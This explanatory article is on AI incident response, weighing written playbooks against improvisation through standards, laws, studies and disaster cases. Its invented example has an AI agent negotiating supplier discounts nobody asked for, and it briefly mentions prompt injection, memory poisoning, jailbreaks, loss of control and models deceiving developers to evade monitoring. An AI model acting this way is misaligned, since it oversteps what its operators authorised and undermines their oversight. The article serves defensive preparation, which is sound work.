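# Prepared playbooks and improvisation in recovering from AI failures

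## Playbooks, improvisation and the course of an incident

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system has failed, limiting the damage, and restoring the system, or at least the job it did. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, and a responder is anyone who detects, contains or repairs one while it is under way. Most of the methods come from computer security, where organisations have long written plans for events such as a virus or a stolen password. But AI systems also fail in ways that nobody planned for, and then responders have to improvise. People disagree about how far responders can rely on the written plan and what they need once it no longer fits.

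In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, to check suppliers' invoices and queue the payments. At two in the morning, the engineer on call gets an alert about an unusual volume of outgoing email. The agent has written to forty suppliers offering to pay early in return for a discount. Eleven have accepted, and it is now rearranging the payment queue to pay them early. Nobody told it to do this, nobody has broken in, and every action is within the agent's permissions. The company's response folder has entries for an outage, a data leak, an attack through malicious input and a chatbot that gives harmful answers, but none for this. Stopping the agent would prevent the morning's payments from going out and leave eleven suppliers with promises that nobody is keeping, while letting it run would allow it to make more promises.

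Under the usual security definition, she may not have an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide from the US standards agency NIST, counts events that threaten information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. An agent using permissions that its owner gave it doesn't fit that wording well. Definitions written for AI are broader. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, covers behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond what an organisation or society will tolerate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses, though they found no consensus on the term as of July 2025.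 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what people monitor, report and investigate; legal definitions are generally narrower.

### The stages of a response

NIST's older model of incident response, still the usual one, has four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, removal of the cause and recovery; and a review afterwards. It dates from a time when, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their revision replaces the four stages with six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and lets organizations apply lessons at any point. AI guidance mostly keeps the older stages.

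During preparation, a team decides who may do what. The engineer's most pressing question is whether she may switch the agent off without waking anyone, and somebody should have answered it months earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains a sample chart in which an AI engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, the lawyers give advice and the communications staff are informed. Other organisations leave the shutdown of critical services to senior leaders, which delays the response if the leaders are asleep. The team also chooses in advance what to log and which model versions to keep, because the later stages depend on those records and versions.

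In detection and analysis, responders decide whether the alert is real, how serious the incident is and whom to call. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. Responders have to choose how much to cut off, and when. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) says every response policy should include guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", meaning whether to keep watching a misbehaving system or step in. Watching produces evidence, but in the wholesaler's case it also allows more discounts. The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain anything, since a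 hasty shutdown can destroy the record of what happened.

Next, responders look for the cause, repair it and decide when to reopen. The order matters because relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the danger that made containment necessary. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* about the most extreme incidents, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The same is true of small incidents. If the engineer restarts the invoice agent with the same instructions and permissions, it will quite possibly go back to negotiating.

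The review comes last. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's schedule, it ideally happens within a week or two of the repair. The team reconstructs the timeline, looks for causes without assigning blame, and updates its procedures. The update can include steps that a responder improvised during the incident, so that the next person has them in writing.

### Playbooks, runbooks and improvisation

A playbook is a written procedure, agreed in advance, for responding to a kind of incident. It sets out who decides, what they do and in what order. A runbook gives step-by-step technical instructions for one task within a response, such as restoring an earlier version of a model. Usage varies between companies. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023), guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud, describes a runbook in roughly the same way, as "a documented process to achieve a specific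 outcome". But AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* uses "playbook" only for guides to investigating an incident. Responders then use a runbook to deal with the cause they find.

Nelson and colleagues consider it impossible to have detailed procedures for every situation. They recommend writing procedures for the most common types of incident and for a few tasks that an emergency might make urgent, such as redeploying the main login system. They left detailed instructions out of their own guide because, they say, such instructions change too often for a static document.

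All six of the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or malicious entries in an agent's memory, although the coalition also has a category called "rogue agentic AI" for agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user says "thanks". Attacks may well be the smaller part of the problem. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, though that count stops before today's agents existed.

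Improvisation means devising and carrying out a response during the event, with the resources available, because no procedure fits or the planned one has failed. *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management* (2007) emphasizes that people develop a new procedure and deploy it almost simultaneously.

Improvisation is a matter of degree. *Improvisation as a Mindset for Organizational Analysis* (Weick, 1998) describes a scale from jazz. At one end, a player interprets a melody, changing an accent here and there. Embellishment and variation are further along, and at the far end the player replaces the melody with something that bears little or no resemblance to it. Incident response has a similar scale. Suppose the wholesaler's folder did contain the step "revoke the agent's access token". The engineer can follow it as written. She can adapt it by removing the agent's right to send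 email but leaving its right to pay invoices. If the token console is down, she can use another tool and block the agent's traffic at the firewall. No step covers the eleven suppliers to whom the agent has made promises, so she has to invent something, perhaps a message that neither honours nor cancels the discounts until somebody with authority is awake to decide.

Weick expects full-scale improvisation to be rare when time is short, because small departures from a model are quicker to start than large ones. He also argues that the further people move from the model, the more they rely on their own experience, so differences in practice and knowledge show most at the far end of the scale. Both points count against treating improvisation as merely what people do when they haven't prepared, as does a line Weick quotes from the bassist Charles Mingus, "you can't improvise on nothing". These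 are arguments from music and product development, not measurements of emergencies.

### The basic means of recovery

Whether responders follow a plan or invent one, they draw on a fairly short list of actions.

| Means | What responders do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Turn off the whole system or one of its features | Half-finished work, and users who depended on it |
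| Rollback | Return the model, its instructions or its settings to an earlier version known to work | Any cause that lies in the data or in an outside service |
| Isolation | Cut the system off from particular tools, data sources or users | Choosing the right thing to cut |
| Revoking credentials | Cancel the keys and tokens through which the system acts | Everything it has already done |
| Manual fallback | Have people do the work that the failed system did | Finding enough people who still know how |

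*AI Security Priorities* (2026) sorts these controls by who holds them. A company that deploys an AI system can disable the application or cut off a compromised integration, but only the provider can retrain the model, freeze its fine-tuning or return it to a known-safe checkpoint. A wholesaler that rents its model may therefore have to call the provider to carry out part of its recovery plan.

Isolating the affected part is harder in an AI system than in conventional incident response, where servers and accounts have fairly clear boundaries. The model, its data and outside services work so closely together that, according to the AI Safety Institute, responders struggle to choose what to isolate and tend to shut down too much. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends building finer controls beforehand so that a team can revoke an agent's access to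 one connector within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. With such a control, the engineer could block the agent's email and still pay the morning's invoices.

### Where a runbook runs out

An invented runbook entry for a shop's support chatbot shows how far written steps can go.

A playbook for a chatbot that gives harmful answers might start when three users complain within an hour, or when the output filter flags more than 1% of replies. Before changing anything, responders save the reported conversations, the chatbot's standing instructions and the model version. They then send each reported question to the test copy ten times and count the harmful replies. If any reported or test reply could lead to injury, they switch the chatbot off and send users to the telephone desk, which the engineer on call may do alone. Otherwise, they add the offending phrases to the block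 list. If anyone changed the model or the instructions in the past week, they roll back to the previous version. They then send each question 200 times. If every reply is clean, they reopen the chatbot fully and watch it for 24 hours. If harmful replies continue, they call the head of AI.

The entry's instructions end at step 7, where a person has to work out what to do, but they can stop working earlier without anybody noticing. Step 4 is at best a temporary measure, since Microsoft advises using block lists for triage and not as a lasting repair. Steps 2, 5 and 6 rest on assumptions that hold for most software but often fail for AI.

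One assumption is that a fault can be reproduced on request. Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same question can bring a different answer each time. Meghnagi and colleagues note that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, which is why investigators reconstruct events from logs instead of re-running them. In step 2, a question that draws a harmful reply 5% of the time will produce none in ten runs with probability 0.95^10, about 60%, and the engineer may dismiss a real incident. Step 6 is more reliable, but 200 runs without a harmful reply are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a harmful reply about 1.5% of the time. If 10,000 people a day ask that question, as many as 150 of them could get a bad answer. Microsoft therefore tells responders to verify a repair through sustained testing and monitoring across varied conditions,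 rather than a single test pass.

The cause is also hard to find. Nobody can read a model's reasons from its internal numbers the way a programmer reads a faulty line of code. The AI Safety Institute warns that when a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, a team that sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell whether an error came from contaminated documents, a faulty outside service or the model making something up. Brennen says understanding a failure can take weeks. A repair, such as new instructions or a new model version, can also change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to re-run a standing set of tests after every change.

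Step 5 is to check whether anyone changed the model or the instructions, and it may turn out that no one did. Most chatbots' models stay fixed between releases, so the AI Safety Institute overstates the case for them when it describes AI that updates itself and evolves during operation. But a chatbot's surroundings still change, because documents change, memories of earlier conversations accumulate, users start asking about new things, and an attacker can plant instructions on a page that the chatbot will read. Rolling back the model does not undo any of this.

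These difficulties mainly affect diagnosis and proving that a repair has worked. They affect steps 1 and 3 much less, because saving the evidence and switching the chatbot off work the same way whatever the cause. There are three positions on how to prepare. Advocates of written procedures, including Meghnagi and colleagues, think an organisation largely determines how an incident will go by preparing and rehearsing its response beforehand. Advocates of improvisation regard it as a distinct capacity and not a sign of failed planning, a view set out in *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center. They therefore think planners should encourage it, as *Planning to improvise* concludes. Advocates of general procedures want responders to have a few actions ready that work before anyone knows the cause. For example, Brennen wants every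 AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

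## The case for writing procedures in advance

Advocates of written procedures expect some AI failures to happen despite efforts to prevent them. Wei and Heim draw on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. They add that audits before release may miss abilities that a model shows only afterwards. Nelson and colleagues say of computer security in general that an organisation can be sure it will have another incident but can't know when. Somebody will therefore have to decide how to respond, and the advocates would rather they did so in advance, when there is time to think, than during the incident.

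### Decisions that are better made early

The most familiar argument is that playbooks help people under stress. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022), a field study of security playbooks, notes that a live data breach may disrupt technicians' thinking. A playbook shows them known good practice and helps them get started. The wholesaler's engineer has to think about the morning's payments, the suppliers, the agent's permissions and her own boss all at once. If a page in the folder lists whom to call and which records to copy, she has two fewer things to work out.

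Even a clear-headed responder may lack the authority to act. *AI Security Priorities* lists "clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions", such as isolating a model or disabling an application, among the conditions for an effective response. This is probably more pressing than it sounds, because responders have an incentive to wait. An engineer who takes a profitable service offline over a false alarm can be blamed for the lost revenue, while the harm from waiting another hour is hard to blame on anyone. If her employer has specified in writing which signs allow her to switch the agent off, she has much less reason to wait.

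Evidence can disappear before anyone thinks to collect it. Sidhu and colleagues say that to explain an AI incident, investigators need records of what users typed, what the agent did, and how its task or permissions changed, as well as the organisation's own records, such as who approved which safeguard. They warn that the memory systems in current agents may not support such tracing, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. A company's lawyers are unlikely to settle a privacy question in the first hour of an incident, but they can do so if given a month beforehand.

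Playbooks also help with staffing. Skilled analysts are scarce, and the person on duty is often junior. One security professional in the study by Stevens and colleagues valued playbooks because they let junior staff act without a senior colleague's guidance when speed matters.

A US executive order on cybersecurity urged government institutions to develop playbooks, and CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, regularly recommends them to operators of critical infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have published response guidance for AI, and AI governance researchers have made the case for playbooks to the companies that build the most capable models.

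### What the procedures contain

The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues, which replaced a 2012 edition in April 2025, bases its recommendations on the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a list of things a well-run organisation should be able to do. Under the guide, staff declare an incident once events meet criteria the organisation has already defined. They rank it against other incidents, escalate it if necessary, contain it and remove the cause. They use a second set of criteria to decide when to start recovery, check that backups are sound before restoring from them, and confirm that the restored systems work normally. They use a third set to decide when recovery is over. The guide contains no ready-made playbooks, and each organisation has to write all these criteria for itself.

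Stevens and colleagues give an example of a filled-in playbook for stolen passwords. The security team creates a "honeyword", a valid login for a fictional employee, and sets up a program that scans the logs for anyone using it. An alert from that program starts the response. An analyst then works out how far the theft extends. If the fake account was on the server that checks logins for the whole network, she assumes the thief has every account on it. The team finds out how the thief got in and looks for signs of the same method on other systems. It locks the affected accounts and tells their users and, where necessary, the authorities. Each user regains access after changing the password.

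A login to an account that nobody owns is a very clear trigger, but an expert who reviewed such a playbook pointed out that an administrator's routine login would also set it off, and the playbook had no step for checking. Triggers for AI incidents are vaguer. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a framework for developers proposed by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The developer first studies how people might misuse the model or how it might go wrong, then picks triggers such as unusual usage patterns or outside reports of misuse. A playbook assigns roles and lines of communication for each case. When a trigger fires, staff grade the incident by its potential impact and urgency.

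The framework includes several containment measures. The developer can block suspected abusers or admit only vetted users. It can limit how often anyone may query the model, which slows large-scale misuse and gives the developer time to analyze the problem. It can also disable a particular ability or bar the model from certain uses, such as running critical infrastructure. The last resort is to shut the model down or even delete parts of it. In the article's invented case, hackers use a model to help attack essential services. The developer blocks them if it can identify them, and otherwise restricts access to vetted users, adds rate limits and switches off the model's ability to act autonomously. Almost none of this works for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

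According to the article, such tools must have named owners and decision-makers, like those in the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart. Several playbooks in the study by Stevens and colleagues instead left the decision to software, which disabled accounts automatically when someone tried to guess passwords. Expert reviewers objected that this could lock out administrators during the response, and one wanted a human to make any decision that affects critical services. An automatic cut-off for the invoice agent would carry a similar risk if it also stopped the morning's payments.

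Reopening is the vaguest part of the AI framework. The article describes developers repairing the underlying problem, perhaps by retraining the model, and revalidating it before returning to normal, but gives no figure for how well it must perform. Changing the password fixes a stolen login, but when a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a hundred times, somebody has to choose an acceptable rate and a number of test runs. The advocates' reasoning suggests choosing both before there is commercial pressure to reopen.

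Developers were slow to publish plans of this kind. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press judged that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear and actionable plans for incidents after release. Anthropic promised internal procedures for scenarios such as severe jailbreaks, in which users bypass a model's safeguards, but its policy gave no further details. This assessment is now old, and the law has changed since.

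### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law also sets deadlines for reporting such incidents, as do New York's RAISE Act and Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies |
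|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | With the Act's high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
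| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, and an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

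Sidhu and colleagues note that the European definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. California's requires no harm in one case, when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's legislators first tied their definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and later adopted California's.

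A company can't meet such deadlines without some preparation. If it has 24 hours to report, it needs to know already which authority to call. Somebody also has to decide whether an event meets the definition, which may be harder than making the call. For example, whether a model deceived its developer depends on the cause of its behaviour, which can take weeks to establish. The playbook therefore has to specify who files a report while the facts are still incomplete. The European Act allows a provider to file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

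However, these laws require much less planning than the advocates want. The wholesaler would almost certainly have nothing to report, because nobody has died, the discounts are hardly serious harm to property, and the company doesn't develop frontier models. The reporting clauses also concern telling the authorities, so a company could meet every deadline and still contain the incident badly. Reporting may also suffer if it leads to punishment. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, say one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to come forward.

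### How experts rank the work

*AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 agenda led by researchers at the security company Irregular and the research institute RAND, ranks response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among its priorities. It criticizes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

To produce the ranking, the researchers interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added their own ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort involved, and two researchers searched for existing work on each project. The researchers then combined the results:

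cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The five importance ratings were converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so the top rating counts ten times as much as the next one down.

Playbooks scored 1.00 for cost-effectiveness and 11.5 for importance. The project with the highest importance score, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is 11.5 for playbooks and about 260 for deterrence. Playbooks scored well on cost-effectiveness because the experts thought them easy, or because few people were already working on them, or both. Their importance contributed little, since only one of the 20 projects whose scores the agenda lists, an online collection of security resources, scored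 lower on importance.

Playbooks rank third in the published list but fourth on the raw scores, because the list leaves out a project on auditing AI companies that scored 1.74 and already appears among the most important priorities. The averages are also sensitive to individual ratings. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would add more than six points to a project's average, over half of what playbooks received. The authors disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, although playbooks aren't among the examples they give.

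A more basic limit is that the experts scored a project to "develop AI-specific incident response recommendations", which a few specialists could do once for everybody. The project doesn't include the considerable effort each company would need to turn those recommendations into procedures its own staff can follow.

### Copied, generic or unused

Sceptics say that real playbooks are not much like the ones this argument assumes, because companies copy them from vendors, fill them with general advice and leave them unused. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) observes that playbooks often exceed 40 pages, many of them not directly relevant to the response. The paper promotes an alternative, in which a language model writes a two- or three-page plan for the incident at hand, so its criticism of playbooks may be biased. But independent evidence supports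 part of the complaint.

Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, collected 1,221 security playbooks that 14 vendors, public bodies and open-source projects had made available. The study also appears in Schlette's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). The median playbook had ten steps. Of the 16,821 steps in total, only 5.5% were countermeasures, such as blocking an address or resetting an account, while 27.5% were for investigation and 13.9% were for opening tickets and sending notifications. The rest directed the flow of the procedure or converted data between formats. The researchers concluded that organisations can't use shared playbooks unchanged. For example, some companies redirect malicious traffic while others block it at the firewall, and a company that expands into a new country may need extra reporting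 steps.

The 5.5% figure makes playbooks look emptier than they are, because most of the collection is code for automation software, in which fetching a file or waiting for a reply counts as a step. A person following written instructions would do these things without noticing. Still, the figure is a reason not to rely on a downloaded AI playbook alone.

There is less support for the charge that organisations copy their playbooks. The same researchers surveyed 147 people, mostly security professionals, and 40% of those who answered the question said their organisation used playbooks from outside. All of them had modified what they took. Most respondents also reported using playbooks, 83.6% for investigation and 68.9% for countermeasures. The most common reason for having them was documentation, though, at 79.7%, and about half the respondents mentioned compliance. The researchers recruited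 through their own professional networks and relied on self-reports, so these figures may make the profession look better than it is. Stevens and colleagues worked with two security-minded companies that had no plan for the attacks in the study, and whose staff had handled the previous year's three security incidents ad hoc.

Their study is the best available test of whether playbooks help, though it is very small. They taught twelve employees two standard methods for writing playbooks, one of them from NIST. Each employee then wrote two playbooks, one on password guessing and one on stolen logins. A playbook took 33 minutes on average with one method and 42 with the other. Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 too thin for real use. Many failed to say whom to contact or left out steps that an experienced person takes for granted, and one put the steps in the wrong order. Experience didn't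 seem to help the writers much. The researchers chose these familiar attacks partly as a best case.

One of the companies then adopted two of the highest-scoring playbooks, and an insider staged attacks on its network without warning. In the first exercise, two experienced employees noticed the attack within 12 minutes and traced it within an hour. They mostly credited their own experience, and one said that "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". A junior colleague with the same playbook took 14 days to notice, although the alert had appeared on screen at least 19 times. In the second exercise, the experienced employee finished in 65 minutes, and the researchers gave up on the junior one after 11 days.

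The staff then rewrote the playbooks, adding exact commands, click-by-click instructions, a table of contents and sheets showing whom to tell what. They walked through both scenarios together, and the company encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. About a month later, the insider staged another login theft. The same junior employee noticed it in three minutes and dealt with it in 90. A colleague who had joined two weeks earlier noticed it in five minutes and dealt with it in 104. Both finished within the researchers' limit of 140 minutes, which is roughly how long many attackers need to spread through a network.

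The advocates reply to the sceptics, fairly, that thin playbooks fail but people can improve them. But the company changed the text, the training and the supervision at once, and nobody faced the attack without a playbook, so the study can't show how much the written steps contributed. Trials of checklists test that question more directly. The junior employee's early failures also came less from the instructions than from not recognising when to follow them. Recognising when to use a playbook may be harder than following it if an AI system's misbehaviour looks like ordinary work, as the invoice agent's did.

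A year later, the company was still using its playbooks and trained with them every month. It had written seven more, all for situations its staff were likely to face. High workloads had kept it from running further exercises.

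## The case for relying on improvisation

A company that writes playbooks only for likely situations still has to deal with unlikely ones. Many disaster researchers think the unlikely ones matter most, because serious emergencies go beyond what plans cover, and that an organisation's capacity to adapt therefore matters more than its documents. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites a blunt version of this view from the sociologist Kathleen Tierney, that an event which doesn't require improvisation is probably not a disaster. This is weak evidence, because it comes close to making the claim true by definition. The better arguments explain why plans fall short and what helps people when they do.

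### What plans can and can't do

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had assumed that users would follow a set plan for each job, and the machine tracked them through a few signals, such as a button press or an open cover. When users misunderstood an instruction, the machine often registered their actions as a valid step and went on to the next instruction, so they didn't notice a mistake that anyone else in the room could have pointed out. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but don't determine its course. She compares them to a canoeist's plan for running rapids. Studying the route from above helps the canoeist start in a good position, but in the water she depends on skill.

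Like the photocopier, a playbook that relies on a few signals can miss problems those signals don't show. For example, a monitor that checked only permissions would have missed the invoice agent's offers to suppliers.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke is harsher about plans for events that nobody has enough experience to plan for, which he calls "fantasy documents". Planners treat the unfamiliar event as a larger version of a familiar one. Oil companies in Alaska, for example, based their plans for huge spills on their experience of cleaning up small ones. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons in 1989, the response fell far short of the plans. Clarke thinks such plans serve mainly to reassure regulators and the public, though the planners may sincerely believe in them. The plans do harm when they persuade people to accept a danger that nobody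 can control.

Clarke's criticism applies less to plans based on more experience. Security teams have dealt with stolen passwords thousands of times, so a playbook for that problem is not a fantasy. A plan for regaining control of an AI system that no one controls is based on far less experience.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky considers how to divide limited resources between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning to bounce back. He recommends anticipation when people can predict what will go wrong and know what to do about it. The less they can predict or the less they know, the more he favours resilience, because a defence against a specific danger is wasted if that danger never arrives, while money, knowledge and organisational capacity are useful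 against almost anything.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a playbook saves six hours in each incident it fits and none in any other, while better logs at the same price save one hour in every incident. The playbook saves more time on average only if it fits more than one in six incidents. A playbook for one of the most common failures may well fit that often, but the twentieth playbook, written for a failure somebody only imagined, probably doesn't. However, average hours saved is the wrong measure if a rare incident could ruin the company.

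*The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), by David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines cope with surprise, assumes that resources are finite and that the world keeps changing. Every team can therefore handle only a limited range of events, and will eventually face one outside that range. A brittle system collapses suddenly when this happens. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch further when surprised. No team can hold enough in reserve by itself, so it needs neighbours who notice when it is running short and lend it some of their capacity. For the wholesaler's engineer, that help could come from a purchasing manager who answers the phone at two in the morning.

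These are general principles, not measurements. According to *Modeling an incident management team as a joint cognitive system* (Son, Sasangohar and colleagues, 2018), resilience is hard to measure, so researchers usually measure things that contribute to it, such as how close a system is running to its limits.

### The Mann Gulch fire

The best-known case in this literature is a disaster in which thirteen men died and another improvised brilliantly. Weick (1993) analyses it in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed at Mann Gulch in Montana. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they would have surrounded by ten the next morning. Their radio broke on landing because its parachute had failed to open. A ranger who had been fighting the fire alone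 joined them.

At about 5:40 that afternoon, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the crew down the gulch towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed over and was burning 200 yards ahead. He turned them round and led them up a very steep slope through tall, dry grass. The flames behind them were 30 feet high and soon moving at about seven miles an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit the grass ahead and told everyone to lie down on the burnt patch. He lay down in the ashes and survived, but none of the other fifteen joined him. Two of them, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and the other thirteen died.

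Nobody knows how Dodge thought of the escape fire. Settlers in novels had used escape fires on the prairie, but there is no evidence that he had heard of them, and most of his experience was in forests, where the trick doesn't work. He did know that a fire needs fuel, and he probably knew the Forest Service's four guidelines for emergencies: to start a backfire, to head for a ridge where fuel is thinner, to turn into the fire and work through it, and to choose for yourself where the fire hits you. Weick argues in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that Dodge's invention fits all four, "if we stretch a bit". If so, his improvisation drew partly on written guidance.

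Weick attributes the crew's refusal to a loss of both understanding and organisation. The men had been explaining away signs that this was not a 10:00 fire. One of them was taking photographs, so they reasoned that the fire couldn't be very serious. The second-in-command normally walked at the back and repeated the foreman's orders, but Dodge had earlier sent him ahead with the crew, which left nobody at the back to check that people understood. According to Weick, the order to drop their tools then took away the men's sense of being a fire crew. When Dodge lit his fire, they thought he had "gone nuts".

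This account is partly conjecture. Maclean started collecting documents 27 years after the fire. By then Dodge was long dead, and the two living witnesses had once changed their testimony about the timing under pressure from an investigator. We also can't know why the men who died ran. They may have had no crisis of identity, and simply seen flames behind them and a man lighting more in their path. The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) questions whether Weick's empirical analyses are right, given how much organisation theory rests on them. At least one detail is wrong. Weick writes that no Forest Service firefighters had burned to death since Mann Gulch, but the Loop fire in California killed twelve members of a Forest Service crew in 1966.

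The escape fire itself isn't in doubt, and the Forest Service later adopted the tactic. Dodge's improvisation became a procedure.

In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) study a similar disaster, a 2013 Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters. They look at an earlier point, when people's own actions help create the situation they will later have to make sense of. At Mann Gulch, for instance, the crew had already walked into the grass before anyone needed an escape fire.

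### How people improvise, step by step

David Mendonça and William Wallace tried to describe an improviser's thinking precisely enough to run the description on a computer. Their paper, *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, starts from research on jazz. Jazz musicians usually improvise on something they already know, such as a standard tune. Researchers call this the referent. In an emergency, the referent might be a familiar procedure or piece of equipment.

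A later paper by Mendonça, Hu and Gu, *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response* (2007), divides improvisation into two stages. Responders first recognise that no planned procedure applies, or that the right one can't be carried out, and then put together a new one. The table breaks these stages into smaller steps and applies them to the invented case of the invoice agent.

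| Step | What the responder does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Notices that no procedure fits or that the planned one is blocked | The folder covers attacks and outages, but this is neither |
| Search | Finds a referent, something familiar that resembles the problem | A junior buyer once made promises he had no authority to make |
| Assemble | Derives a new procedure from it | Stop the agent's email and tell suppliers that a manager will confirm any offer |
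| Check | Makes sure people can do it in the time available | The engineer can block email herself, but only a manager may write to suppliers |
| Communicate | Explains the new procedure to the others involved | She wakes the purchasing manager before the payments run |

Responders can easily recognize that they need to depart from the plan when, for example, a fire engine it names is busy. It is harder when the plan is still feasible but has become a bad idea. Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace give the example of a fire on which using water could make things worse. To put together a new response, responders may only have to substitute one thing for another, such as a school bus for an ambulance, or they may have the harder task of devising something new, such as using fire engines as mobile showers after a chemical accident.

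The 2007 program finds substitutes for resources that are unavailable. In its example, a simulated cargo ship fire, the plan sends a particular pumper truck to collect another resource and take it to the fire. That truck is busy, so the program searches for free vehicles with drivers and finds three ambulances, a helicopter and a second pumper truck. It scores how closely each one matches the original truck on five equally weighted features: what it is, its general type, which service it belongs to, where it is and which goals it can serve. The program chooses the second pumper truck, which differs only in location. The helicopter could also help to control the fire but belongs to a different service, and the ambulances have little in common with a pumper truck except being vehicles. If no free vehicle had a driver, the program would pick one without and send a driver to it.

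Replacing one fire engine with another is a minimal form of improvisation. The program doesn't check whether the original plan made sense, and it searches for substitutes only within the same broad group, such as vehicles or boats. A human also has to decide when to abandon the plan. Mendonça and colleagues were still checking the model against human reasoning when they published it, so it describes the steps of improvisation but doesn't show that using it helps anyone improvise better.

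They also point out that severe events and short deadlines may discourage people from considering that they are in a situation nobody planned for. People may therefore be slowest to start improvising in the emergencies that most require it. The junior employee in the study by Stevens and colleagues had the opposite problem, since he didn't notice that his playbook applied.

### New York's emergency operations centre

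On 11 September 2001, New York City had a $13 million emergency operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, where up to 68 agencies could coordinate their work. City staff activated it after the first plane struck, evacuated it that morning and lost it when the building collapsed late that afternoon. They had to manage the largest emergency in the city's history without the centre they had planned to use.

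James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, went to New York within days of the September 11 attacks and watched the response from inside. They published their analysis as *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003).

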